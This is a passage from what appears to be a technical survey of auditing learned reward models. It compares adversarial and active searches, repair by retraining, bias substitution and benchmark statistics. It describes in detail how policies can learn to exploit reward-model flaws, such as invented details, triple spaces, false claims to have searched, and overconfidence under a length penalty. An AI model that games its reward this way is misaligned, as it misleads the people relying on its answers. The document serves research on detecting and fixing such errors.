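The active searches newly identified the triple spaces, the unsourced quotations and the particular artefacts that Adv-RM exposed. The preference for invented details was only partly new. Wang and colleagues present it as support for an earlier finding by Wen and colleagues (2024) that RLHF can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

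The searches therefore contributed mainly errors that nobody would have thought to test for. Some of these may matter less in practice than the familiar ones. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn a bias if the text the reward model favours is very different from what the policy normally produces, but they add that it's hard to predict which biases a policy will learn during optimisation.

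### Why each scheme favours certain errors

A search for errors needs a way to tell good behaviour from bad, either before or while it runs. The method used largely determines which errors the search can find.

| Scheme | How it identifies bad scores | Errors it favours | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | A second reward model gives a low score | Artefacts peculiar to one reward model | Errors that both reward models share |
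| Zhang and colleagues' attack | The text is gibberish by design | Extreme extrapolation | Errors in readable text |
| REFORM | A well-behaved or badly behaved policy wrote the response | High or low scores for variations on typical responses | Errors that the policy shares |
| ReQueST | A person labels the behaviour | Extrapolation, especially at extreme rewards | Small biases, and events the simulator can't depict |
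| Wang and colleagues' search | A language model compares two versions | Biases that a sentence can describe and a small edit can add | Good attributes scored too low, and faults in a response's overall structure |
| Scoring every token | Researchers inspect the ranking | Odd values for words | Anything that depends on context |
| ARGO | Someone reads the rubric afterwards | Broad preferences that affect many choices | Rare errors and those limited to a few prompts |

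Adv-RM tends to produce strange text because two reward models with similar training agree on most ordinary responses, where their training data constrain their scores. The data provide little constraint on unusual text, so chance differences between the models have more influence there, and the attacking policy earns its reward by exploiting them. Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that Adv-RM's examples are not very diverse, which is plausible if the policy finds one reliable exploit and keeps repeating it.

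Wang and colleagues' search has almost the opposite tendency. It needs attributes that a language model can name and add with a minimal edit, and its instructions discourage proposals that would require major changes. This makes the comparisons cleaner but excludes faults such as misordered steps in an argument, because creating or correcting that fault would mean rewriting most of the answer.

ARGO favours broad preferences because its objective averages over all pairs. If a bias changes the reward model's choice in one pair in 100, leaving it out of the rubric lowers agreement by at most about one percentage point, while a mistake about the importance of accuracy could lower it much more. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that a single rubric can be too coarse for a mixed set of tasks, and suggest adding criteria that depend on the prompt.

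An auditor who runs two searches should therefore choose ones that identify bad behaviour in different ways. Two searches based on disagreement between similar reward models would probably miss the same errors.

### What all the schemes tend to miss

None of these methods can confirm an error that the judge also makes. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of language-model judge to matter little, provided that it is capable and aligned with human values. But if their judge preferred vague answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found other language models do, vagueness would have a win rate above 0.5, and the search would treat it as a good quality and discard it. Their judge was newer than those models and may not have this preference, but an auditor should have people check a sample of the discarded attributes.

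These searches also often miss attributes that are absent from the samples. Wang and colleagues' search can reach some of them by mutating earlier proposals, but its first proposals come from the samples. It found the triple-space bias by mutating a proposal about spelling mistakes, which it had made because one sampled answer contained a typo. Without that typo, it might never have tested spacing. ReQueST is similarly limited to what its simulator has learned to depict.

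The biggest gap may be in long tasks, because most of these methods use short responses to a single prompt. Wang and colleagues discarded any sampled answer longer than 1,024 tokens. Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with verifiable answers and acknowledge that many important tasks have none. A reward model for an agent that works for hours on a large program could make errors that appear only when someone checks the finished work, and a search built on short answers would not find them.

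Longer responses alone would not solve this, because the judge also has to recognise the fault. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes the requirement explicit in a search aimed at written rubrics instead of a trained reward model. An attacking language model, guided by a record of its earlier attempts, writes a response and names a possible defect in it. The attack succeeds only if

$$s(x,y;\mathcal{R})=1\quad\text{and}\quad q=1$$

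The first condition means that the response $y$ gets full marks under the rubric $\mathcal{R}$. The second means that an independent judge confirms that the defect is present and that it substantially lowers the response's quality. If the defect is real but the judge can't recognise it, $q$ is 0 and the search records a failed attack.

A judge who compared only screenshots of the web page with broken buttons would probably have agreed with the reward model, because finding the fault required pressing the buttons.

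## Whether repairing the errors found improves training

An error in a reward model harms a policy only if training leads the policy to exploit it. Wang and colleagues doubt that a policy will learn to exploit every bias their search finds, because the text the reward model overrates may be very unlike what a policy writes.

How likely it is depends on how common the text is to begin with. In standard RLHF, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ on drift from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best possible policy is

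$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and an attribute adds 1 point to the score of any response. At the optimum, the odds that a response has the attribute rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If 15 per cent of responses have it at first, as with the false claims to have run a search, practically all will end up with it. If only one response in ten million has it at first, the share rises to about one in 450.

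Actual training may never encounter a rare error, because it reinforces only the responses that the policy produces. A run that samples 100,000 responses has about a 1 per cent chance of producing text that occurs once in ten million responses.

A policy could also reach odd text gradually, if each step towards it earned more reward. But a policy would not have followed the route that led Wang and colleagues' search to triple spaces. The search began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the score by 0.40, and moved on to repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76. Only the third attribute, extra spacing, raised the score. The search kept the first two because they lowered the score so much, whereas training would have pushed a policy away from both.

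Invented details are a more plausible danger, since language models produce them anyway. Wang and colleagues speculate that RLHF makes answers more convincing partly because reward models prefer such details. Researchers can test whether the errors matter by repairing a reward model and checking whether policies trained on it are better.

### Retraining on Adv-RM's cases

Bukharin and colleagues turned the responses found by Adv-RM into training data without asking anyone to label them. In each new preference pair, the rejected response came from the attacking policy, and the chosen one was an ordinary response to the same prompt that scored above average but below the rejected one. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. They stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer succeeded.

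They then trained policies on the repaired reward models and measured reward hacking. In the simulation, they tracked the gold reward during training to see when a policy's true quality stopped improving. The real preference data had no gold reward, so they used Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the reward model Nemotron 70B to assess the policies on 128 held-out prompts.

On the real data, policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the ordinary way, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as three times. In the simulation, the best gold reward reached during training rose only slightly. So the main benefit was that training could run longer without going wrong, which matters because developers can't always tell when to stop.

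The improvement does not prove that ordinary policies would have exploited the particular errors Adv-RM found. Bukharin and colleagues deliberately overtrained a policy, and even that policy seldom wrote responses as bad as the attacking policy's. The added pairs may have worked by training the reward model to give lower scores to unfamiliar text in general. RRM, a rival method that adds responses from other prompts without searching for errors, was also a strong baseline. But training was much more stable with Adv-RM's pairs than with RRM's, so the choice of cases seems to have mattered.

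In the simulation, repairing the reward model with about 1,000 pairs gave the best policies, and using more pairs made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

Automatic labelling is another risk. Human judges did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron reward models, so training a new reward model on such cases without checking them would include some doubtful labels.

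### Retraining on REFORM's cases

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* also uses the errors it finds as training data. Its method, REFORM, starts with the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs most influence what the model learns. For each pair, it writes a version of the good response that the model scores too low and a version of the bad response that the model scores too high. It keeps only the versions that reverse the ranking, pairs each good version with the original bad response and each bad version with the original good response, and trains a new reward model on the old and new pairs.

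One dataset grew by 10 per cent, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. That is two new pairs for every pair selected, the number expected if every attempt succeeded and the filter discarded nothing. This would be surprising for the pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, so the published total may be nominal rather than an actual count.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the new reward models on responses altered in four ways:

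- adding unnecessary length
- capitalising harmful words
- repeating harmful phrases
- misspelling harmful words

On average, the four alterations reduced the share of pairs ranked correctly by less for REFORM's reward models than for ordinary ones or those trained with RRM, although REFORM's did slightly worse on capitalisation. RRM used eight times as many pairs as the original dataset. REFORM was not given these alterations as targets, so the result suggests that the repair extends somewhat beyond the cases it found. The alterations may overlap considerably with those cases, though, since the responses REFORM generated could be full of misspellings.

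Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28 to 62.69 per cent on one dataset and from 68.75 to 67.01 per cent on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to 3 and 9 pairs.

The researchers then used the repaired reward model for best-of-N sampling and for two kinds of policy training. Gemini's harmlessness ratings of the resulting responses stayed the same or rose slightly. The responses remained about as readable, with small changes in diversity. These results are evidence that the repair did no obvious damage, but Adv-RM's experiment is better evidence on whether a policy can train longer before it starts to exploit the reward model.

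Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim their reward models are universally robust, for instance to paraphrases in different styles. Generating every possible failure as text could be intractable, and they think guaranteeing robustness would require working with the model's internal representations.

### What a failed repeat search leaves open

When Adv-RM's attack fails after two rounds, the reward model has become robust to that attack. It may still contain many errors that the attack can't find.

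Suppose a reward model overrates missing punctuation, repeated prompts and flattery, and the second reward model used for comparison also overrates flattery. The first round might find and repair the error with missing punctuation, and the second the error with repeated prompts. The third round finds nothing, because the attacking policy earns no reward for responses that both models score highly. The reward model still overrates flattery, which is the error that an ordinary policy is most likely to learn.

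Retraining can make this blind spot larger if the second reward model also learns from the added pairs, because the two models will then agree more often on similar text, whether or not the labels were right. Small biases and underrated good responses would also remain uncorrected after any number of rounds, because Adv-RM doesn't search for them.

The search budget may also have become too small, a problem Tamber and colleagues noted in their own tests. Retraining removes the easiest exploits first, so the remaining ones probably take more effort to find, and a search with the same budget may end too early.

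After repairing a reward model with Adv-RM, an auditor should therefore check it with a different kind of search, such as Wang and colleagues', or have people read the highest-scoring responses of a newly trained policy. Reading those responses matters most if the repair has changed what the policy writes.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Biases in a reward model are often linked. For example, long answers have more room for expressions of doubt, so a correction that discourages length may also discourage doubt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens when a policy trains on a corrected reward.

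They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with Skywork-V2-8B as the reward model. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. To correct for length, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}}{100}$$

The experiments used $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. The table compares training with no penalty ($\lambda = 0$) and with the strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$).

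| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction worked. Sycophancy did not change significantly either. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes.

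Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to redirected optimisation pressure. The policy could no longer gain as much reward from length, so it gained more from sounding confident, which reward models also favour. Part of the drop in accuracy may have a simpler cause, which is that a policy under pressure to be brief has less room to work out an answer.

The length penalty was also severe. With $\lambda=8$, a response gains 2.7 points by being 34 tokens shorter. Wang and colleagues found that invented details raised this reward model's scores by slightly less than that. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models already penalise padding, so this one may have needed no length correction. The experiment shows that substitution can happen, but not how often a carefully measured correction would cause it.

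Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome of a correction by comparing the policies trained before and after it. They check whether true quality has changed and whether any other unwanted attribute has become more or less common.

| Change in true quality | Other unwanted attributes unchanged | Another unwanted attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
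| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty falls in the bottom right cell. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't reliably distinguish a successful correction from an overcorrection or a harmful substitution, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set but different starting policies. The test scores are identical in all four cases, but the trained policies fall in different cells of the table.

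They also re-examined a published length correction on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, but this figure pools responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter answers, and in three of those four this preference was stronger than the original length bias. Best-of-N sampling only compares responses to the same prompt, so the pooled figure doesn't measure the length bias that affects it.

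The same test covered the correction that Fein and colleagues had proposed, which removes a bias from the reward model's internal representation. The correction improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so they were testing their own method.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, none of which came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. They recommend testing each correction with best-of-N sampling or a short training run, on at least two different starting policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Such a test would still miss changes in other attributes, such as a policy starting to put extra spaces between words.

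### What newer corrections need to know beforehand

*BiasReducer* needs a list of attributes in advance, such as length, confidence and emoji use, along with labelled preference pairs and rewrites that vary each attribute. It uses these to learn a separate adjustment to the reward model's final layer for each attribute. It then selects the adjustments that matter most for a new dataset, without using preference labels for that dataset. It can't correct a preference for triple spaces unless spacing is on the list.

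Its researchers trained policies with GRPO and found that a corrected version of RM-Mistral-7B produced less verbose and less sycophantic policies than the original. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of one policy's responses 4.53 out of 10, up from 4.29 with the original, and the other's 4.01, down from 4.02. These comparisons don't include the policies' confidence, which shifted under Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty.

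The method Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) use in *Patterning in Practice* requires a benchmark that already measures the bias, but not a description of the bias. They used RM-Bench, whose hard pairs set a plain correct answer against a longer or more heavily formatted wrong one. In its easy pairs, the correct answer has the fancier style. For each of 74,508 training pairs, they estimated the pair's "susceptibility", which is how giving it more weight would change the reward model's loss on each part of the benchmark. They then calculated weights that should lower the loss on hard pairs and raise it on easy ones, and retrained the model. About 5 per cent of the training pairs received negative weights, which they implemented by swapping the labels.

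Accuracy on the hard pairs rose by 14.2 percentage points, but accuracy on the easy pairs fell by 14.0, so overall accuracy barely changed. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell most for harmless requests that a chatbot should answer, from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. The researchers suspected that the new weights had discouraged long answers so strongly that the model now often scored short refusals higher. They traced much of the damage to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed this with an ablation. These figures measure the reward model's accuracy, not the behaviour of a policy trained on it.

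An active search could supply what both methods lack. *RewardExplainer* already chooses which biases to correct by having GPT-5.5 merge and filter its confirmed explanations into a final list. Wang and colleagues' pairs with and without triple spaces could serve as a small benchmark for reweighting the training data.

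## Active querying compared with a fixed test set

Rare errors are the main weakness of a fixed test set. A random set of 500 pairs will probably miss an error that affects one pair in 1,000. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected pair, an evaluator needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

pairs, where $p$ is the share of pairs that are errors. For one error in 1,000, that is about 3,000 pairs. If a search can propose pairs of which one in ten is an error, 29 verdicts are enough.

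The rare error would also be hard to recognise in the larger set. A reward model that misranks 10 per cent of pairs for ordinary reasons would make about 300 other errors among the 3,000, and the evaluator would have to notice that the rare one was different. A search that produces ten cases of the same kind makes the pattern much easier to see.

However, a random set is informative even when it contains no errors. If the judge and the reward model agree on all 500 pairs, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.6 per cent in the population those pairs came from. An active search that finds no errors doesn't support such a limit, because the evaluator doesn't know how likely the search was to find an error if there was one.

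### Finding errors and estimating their rate

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 pairs. A second reward model disagrees strongly on 100 of them, and half of these are errors. Of the other 9,900 pairs, 1 per cent are errors. The pool therefore has about 149 errors, a true rate of 1.49 per cent. The auditor doesn't know these rates and can obtain 200 verdicts.

If the auditor samples the two groups separately, the standard error of the estimated rate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is

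$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

where $W_h$ is a group's share of the pool, $p_h$ its error rate and $n_h$ the number of verdicts spent on it. The table compares four ways to spend the 200 verdicts, ignoring a small correction for drawing from a finite pool.

| Ordinary pairs / suspicious pairs | Errors found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random, usually about 198 / 2 | 3 | 0.86 points |
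| 190 / 10 | 7 | 0.73 points |
| 133 / 67 | 35 | 0.86 points |
| 100 / 100 | 51 | 0.99 points |

The even split finds 17 times as many errors as random sampling. But 51 errors in 200 verdicts is a raw rate of 25.5 per cent, about 17 times the true rate. To correct it, the auditor weights each group's rate by its share of the pool: $0.99\times1\%+0.01\times50\%=1.49\%$. The corrected estimate is right on average but less precise than the one from random sampling, because only 100 verdicts represent the 9,900 ordinary pairs.

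The 190/10 split gives the most precise estimate. It follows Neyman allocation, which assigns each group verdicts in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. Random sampling would need about 274 verdicts to match that precision.

An auditor who wants both results can use the 133/67 split, which estimates the rate as precisely as random sampling and finds about 12 times as many errors. This depends on the suspicious group having a higher error rate. If its rate were also 1 per cent, the 133/67 split would find two errors and have a standard error of 0.85 points, compared with 0.70 for random sampling. The 190/10 split would be almost as precise as random sampling. Gleave and Irving's weak results with ensemble disagreement are a reason to test a few suspicious pairs before using a third of the budget on them.

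### Weighting an active sample

The active testing method of Kossen and colleagues makes the same kind of correction case by case, and can change each case's probability of selection after every verdict. The estimated error rate is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\ell_m,\qquad v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m}-1\right)$$

$N$ is the size of the pool and $M$ is the number of verdicts. The loss $\ell_m$ is 1 if the $m$-th case is an error and 0 if not. The auditor drew that case from those remaining with probability $q_m$. Under uniform sampling, the probability would have been $u_m$, which is 1 divided by the number of cases remaining. If $q_m$ always equals $u_m$, every weight is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary average.

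With 10,000 cases and 200 verdicts, the first case drawn gets a weight of 0.12 if its probability was ten times the uniform probability, and 9.8 if it was a tenth. If a case with a weight of 9.8 is an error, it alone adds 4.9 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is still right on average over many audits, but one such error can make a single audit's estimate badly wrong. Kossen and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for every case.

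They use a helper model to predict the correct labels, then sample each case in proportion to its expected loss. For a reward model, the helper could be a second reward model. If the helper predicted every verdict perfectly, a single query would reveal the exact error rate. A helper that gives only the probability of an error on each pair is much less useful. In the example above, sampling in proportion to that probability sends about 67 of the 200 queries to the suspicious pairs, which gives the same precision as random sampling.

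On standard image-classification tasks, active testing needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. The choice of helper mattered a great deal. With little training data, choosing clothing images by a neural network's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling, presumably because the network's uncertainty estimates were poor. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, worked best, even though it took less computation. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the forest making different mistakes from the network, which is also what an auditor wants from Adv-RM's second reward model.

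They also found that expected information gain is a poor criterion for choosing test cases. It gives low scores to cases with noisy labels, but errors on those cases count towards the error rate as much as any others.

The weights require a known probability of selection. Adv-RM and REFORM don't provide one, because they write new responses instead of drawing from a pool. In principle, an auditor could weight each response by the deployed policy's probability of writing it, divided by the attacking policy's probability. Over long responses these ratios become extreme. If the deployed policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5 per cent lower than the attacking policy does, the ratio is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004. Such searches can find errors, but estimating how common the errors are usually requires a separate random sample.

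### Active testing on language models and judges

Berrada and colleagues applied active testing to language models and found one clear failure. The same 70-billion-parameter model served as both target and helper, and the task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Many of the dataset's labels were wrong, including 67 per cent of those for the 136 sentences on which the target had the highest loss. Removing all 136 sentences solved the problem.

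The helper probably agreed with the target on these sentences, so the method seldom drew them and gave them large weights when it did. A helper with 7 billion parameters worked well on the same task. An audit of a reward model could easily have the same problem, since judges are often wrong on a fifth or more of pairs.

An auditor usually runs active testing only once and needs to know how far to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues estimate the result's uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses from that run. Their approximate 95 per cent intervals contained the true size of the error 88 per cent of the time, so they are useful but somewhat too narrow.

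Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted Kossen and colleagues' weighting to tasks where a model writes out its answer. They tried two versions, each with a different measure of the helper's uncertainty, and neither beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the helper is confident about a case that is difficult for the target.

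Their alternative sorts cases into five groups. The helper answers each question ten times, and the method measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions on which all ten agree form one group, and the rest fall into four equal groups by level of disagreement. The method then divides the labels among the groups with an approximate Neyman rule:

$$m_h\propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+0.75\right)$$

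$N_h$ is the size of group $h$, and $p_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The method samples at random within each group. It reduced the number of labels needed by 22.9 per cent on average.

The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the constant 0.75 is always the larger term. A case in the most uncertain group is at most 1.67 times as likely to get a label as one in the most certain group. The method therefore stays close to proportional sampling, which protects it from a bad helper, but it won't find many more errors than a random sample would.

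Another use of these ideas is to check the judge. An auditor who wants to replace people with a language model first has to learn how closely its scores follow theirs, which requires human labels. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, choose which texts people should label:

1. Several other language models score every text in the pool.
2. The method computes how well the judge's scores agree with those of the other models across the whole pool.
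3. It draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which this agreement is closest to its value for the whole pool.
4. People label the texts in that subset.

Across 75 combinations of dataset, scoring criterion and judge, and budgets of 5 to 50 labels, the method's average error was 18.7 per cent lower than that of a random subset. It needed 32.5 per cent fewer labels to match the precision of random selection. Yet it beat random selection in only 53.8 per cent of individual trials, and in about half of the trials at 50 labels. Its main benefit may be avoiding unusually bad subsets, which helps on average but does not guarantee that a particular audit will gain.

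The method chooses all its texts before anyone labels them, so the labels don't affect which texts it chooses. Unell and colleagues expect that choosing texts adaptively would improve the method further.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) describes an estimator that starts with a cheap rating for each case and buys an expensive one only when it is worth the cost. Suppose a language model labels every pair and a person checks each pair with a probability of one in ten. When the person finds a mistake, the estimator counts the correction ten times to account for similar mistakes in the unchecked pairs. An auditor could check more often where the language model is likely to be wrong, and the estimate would stay unbiased if the auditor knows the probability of each check.

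None of these experiments estimates the error rate of a trained reward model. Their savings are also modest compared with the advantage of a search that raises the share of errors among queried cases from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

### What fixed benchmarks do well

A random test set gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate in the population it comes from, without a helper model or reweighting. It also lets evaluators compare models precisely, because every model is tested on the same cases.

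Suppose one reward model gets 80 per cent of 2,000 pairs right and another gets 82 per cent. If each were tested on its own random set, the difference would have a standard error of 1.24 points and could easily be due to chance. If both were tested on the same set and disagreed on only 6 per cent of pairs, the standard error would be 0.55 points, and the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

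A benchmark with 3,000 verdicts costs as much to label as ten searches with 300 verdicts each, but developers can use it on hundreds of reward models. They can also rerun the same cases after each change to a model.

RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench are two of the main benchmarks for language reward models. RewardBench 2 covers factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones. RM-Bench varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. The scores in the table come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

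| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 |

Skywork-V2-8B, the Llama-based model in the same series, outperformed all other open reward models on every benchmark in that paper. In 2026, Fein and colleagues still ranked it first on RewardBench 2.

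A benchmark score depends on the benchmark's cases and scoring rule as well as the reward model. The Qwen-based 8B model scores 93.7 on the original RewardBench and 78.2 on RewardBench 2. If it had an independent 93.7 per cent chance of ranking a good response above each bad one, it would rank the good response above three bad ones only 82 per cent of the time, so RewardBench 2's stricter scoring rule could account for most of the drop. Neither score measures how often the model would misjudge responses in a particular company's chatbot.

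### A high score with ten confirmed biases

Skywork-V2-8B led RewardBench 2 when Wang and colleagues confirmed ten biases in it. A model can score well despite such biases because a benchmark counts only the pairs the model ranks wrongly, and a bias reverses few rankings. If one benchmark pair in 1,000 had triple spaces in the worse response, fixing a bias toward triple spaces could raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A bias that adds one point to a response's reward also leaves the ranking unchanged if the better response would otherwise lead by more than one point. Some biases may even raise the benchmark score. For example, a preference for specific detail helps when the detailed answers in the test set are true.

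The developers of Skywork-V2-8B had themselves used a form of active querying. In each of eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on preference pairs that people had verified, then searched a large pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong. For each verified pair, they retrieved up to $k$ similar ones:

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

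Here $p$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the correct verdict. The method retrieved up to eight other pairs for each misranked pair, four for a pair ranked correctly with 60 per cent confidence, and one for a pair ranked correctly with 90 per cent confidence. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples.

This procedure looks for new cases near known errors, so it has no starting point for finding a bias that produced no errors on the verified pairs. It also drew cases from existing preference data, in which odd spacing is presumably rare, whereas Wang and colleagues' search could create the odd spacing.

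Developers can extend a fixed set by altering its cases. *reWordBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) transforms the inputs of RewardBench in ways, such as paraphrasing, that should not change which response is better. Leading reward models were substantially less accurate on the transformed inputs, sometimes scoring well below random guessing. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult subset. A transformed benchmark exposes errors that the original cases miss, and the test can still be repeated. But someone has to think of each transformation beforehand, and the results for one don't determine which to try next.

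### Does benchmark accuracy predict training outcomes?

High scores on the original RewardBench are a weak guide to how well a reward model performs elsewhere. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that raising the score from about 80 to more than 90 brought no consistent gain on seven newer benchmarks. They also cite several studies in which RewardBench scores were weakly or even inversely related to the results of best-of-N sampling or policy training.

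This may be partly because the leading models are so alike. Sixteen of the top 20 on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. When scores differ little, random variation can easily hide a real relationship. Developers may also have tuned their models to a public test set.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 in 2025 to improve on earlier benchmarks. They report that its scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-N sampling. For policy training, a good score was not enough, because results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of language models. A fixed benchmark can't capture that dependence because it scores the reward model without a policy.

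Held-out error was also a poor guide to agents' performance in Rahtz and colleagues' three-dimensional world.

### Low test error and high regret

Theory explains how a reward model can pass a test and still produce a bad policy. Regret measures how much true reward a policy gives up, on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)=\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{worst}})}$$

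$J$ is a policy's expected true reward. Now let $E$ be the reward model's average absolute error on the test distribution, and let $d(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ in that distribution. No single response can contribute more than the whole average, so

$$|r(y)-r_{\text{true}}(y)|\le \frac{E}{d(y)}$$

Suppose $E$ is 0.001. If every response makes up at least 1 per cent of the test distribution, no score can be wrong by more than 0.1, and a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response loses at most 0.2 points of true reward. But if one response has a probability of one in a million, its score could be 1,000 points too high while $E$ stays at 0.001, and a policy trained on this reward model would tend to produce that response.

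Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove general versions of both results in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). For a given test distribution that covers every possibility, a low enough test error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed test error, however low, there are distributions on which a reward model can achieve it and still lead to high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises drift from the starting policy, as RLHF does.

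The guarantee is of little practical use for language. There are $10^{50}$ possible responses of only ten tokens, so some must have a probability no greater than $10^{-50}$. No test could show that the error is low enough to rule out a large mistake on any of them.

Active querying helps by testing responses that almost never appear in the original distribution, especially those that optimisation would lead a policy to produce. It can expose a particular dangerous error, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because no search covers all the other possible errors. This advantage may disappear when the later cases resemble the earlier ones, as it did for ReQueST when the training and test environments were the same.

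### Choosing test cases by disagreement

One project used active selection to rank reward models, which is normally a job for fixed benchmarks. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts with five responses each. After rescaling every model's scores to run from 0 to 1, they looked for the pairs of responses with the largest discrepancy between two models, $A$ and $B$:

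$$D=\Big|\big[s_A(y_1)-s_A(y_2)\big]-\big[s_B(y_1)-s_B(y_2)\big]\Big|$$

If $A$ scores the first response 0.4 higher and $B$ scores it 0.3 lower, the discrepancy is 0.7. The researchers took the ten largest discrepancies for each of the 45 pairs of models and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which response was better in each of these 450 cases. They then ranked the models by how often their preferences matched Claude's.

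Skywork-V2-8B, the leader of RewardBench 2, came last. The judge agreed with it in only 24.9 per cent of its cases, compared with 91.6 per cent for the older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which came first. The low rate doesn't mean that Skywork-V2-8B is wrong three-quarters of the time. When two models rank a pair in opposite orders, the judge can agree with only one of them, so the rates should average about 50 per cent however good the models are. The ten published rates average 49.9 per cent.

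Extreme cases also strongly affect the ranking. A model's highest and lowest scores determine how its margins are rescaled, and a model that is right on nearly all pairs but makes a few enormous mistakes could finish last. Those mistakes may matter more than average accuracy to someone worried about reward hacking, but less to someone who wants to filter ordinary responses.

The errors were apparently not subtle, as the better response seems to be fairly clear in the cases with the largest discrepancies. Three language-processing researchers also judged 200 of the cases, and Claude agreed with their majority verdict 94.5 per cent of the time, well above the 70 to 80 per cent agreement that is usual between language models and people.

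Luo and colleagues repeated the procedure five times with different prompts and response-writing models. The rankings barely changed, whereas rankings based on the same number of randomly chosen response pairs varied much more. But the random comparison was weak because it assigned ten random response pairs to each pair of reward models, and the two models would have agreed on many of them. A normal benchmark would use all 450 verdicts to score all ten reward models. A model with 75 per cent accuracy would then have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which might be small enough to separate many of the models. Stable rankings can also be inaccurate, since a method that overweights extreme cases can do so consistently.

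### Turning found errors into test sets

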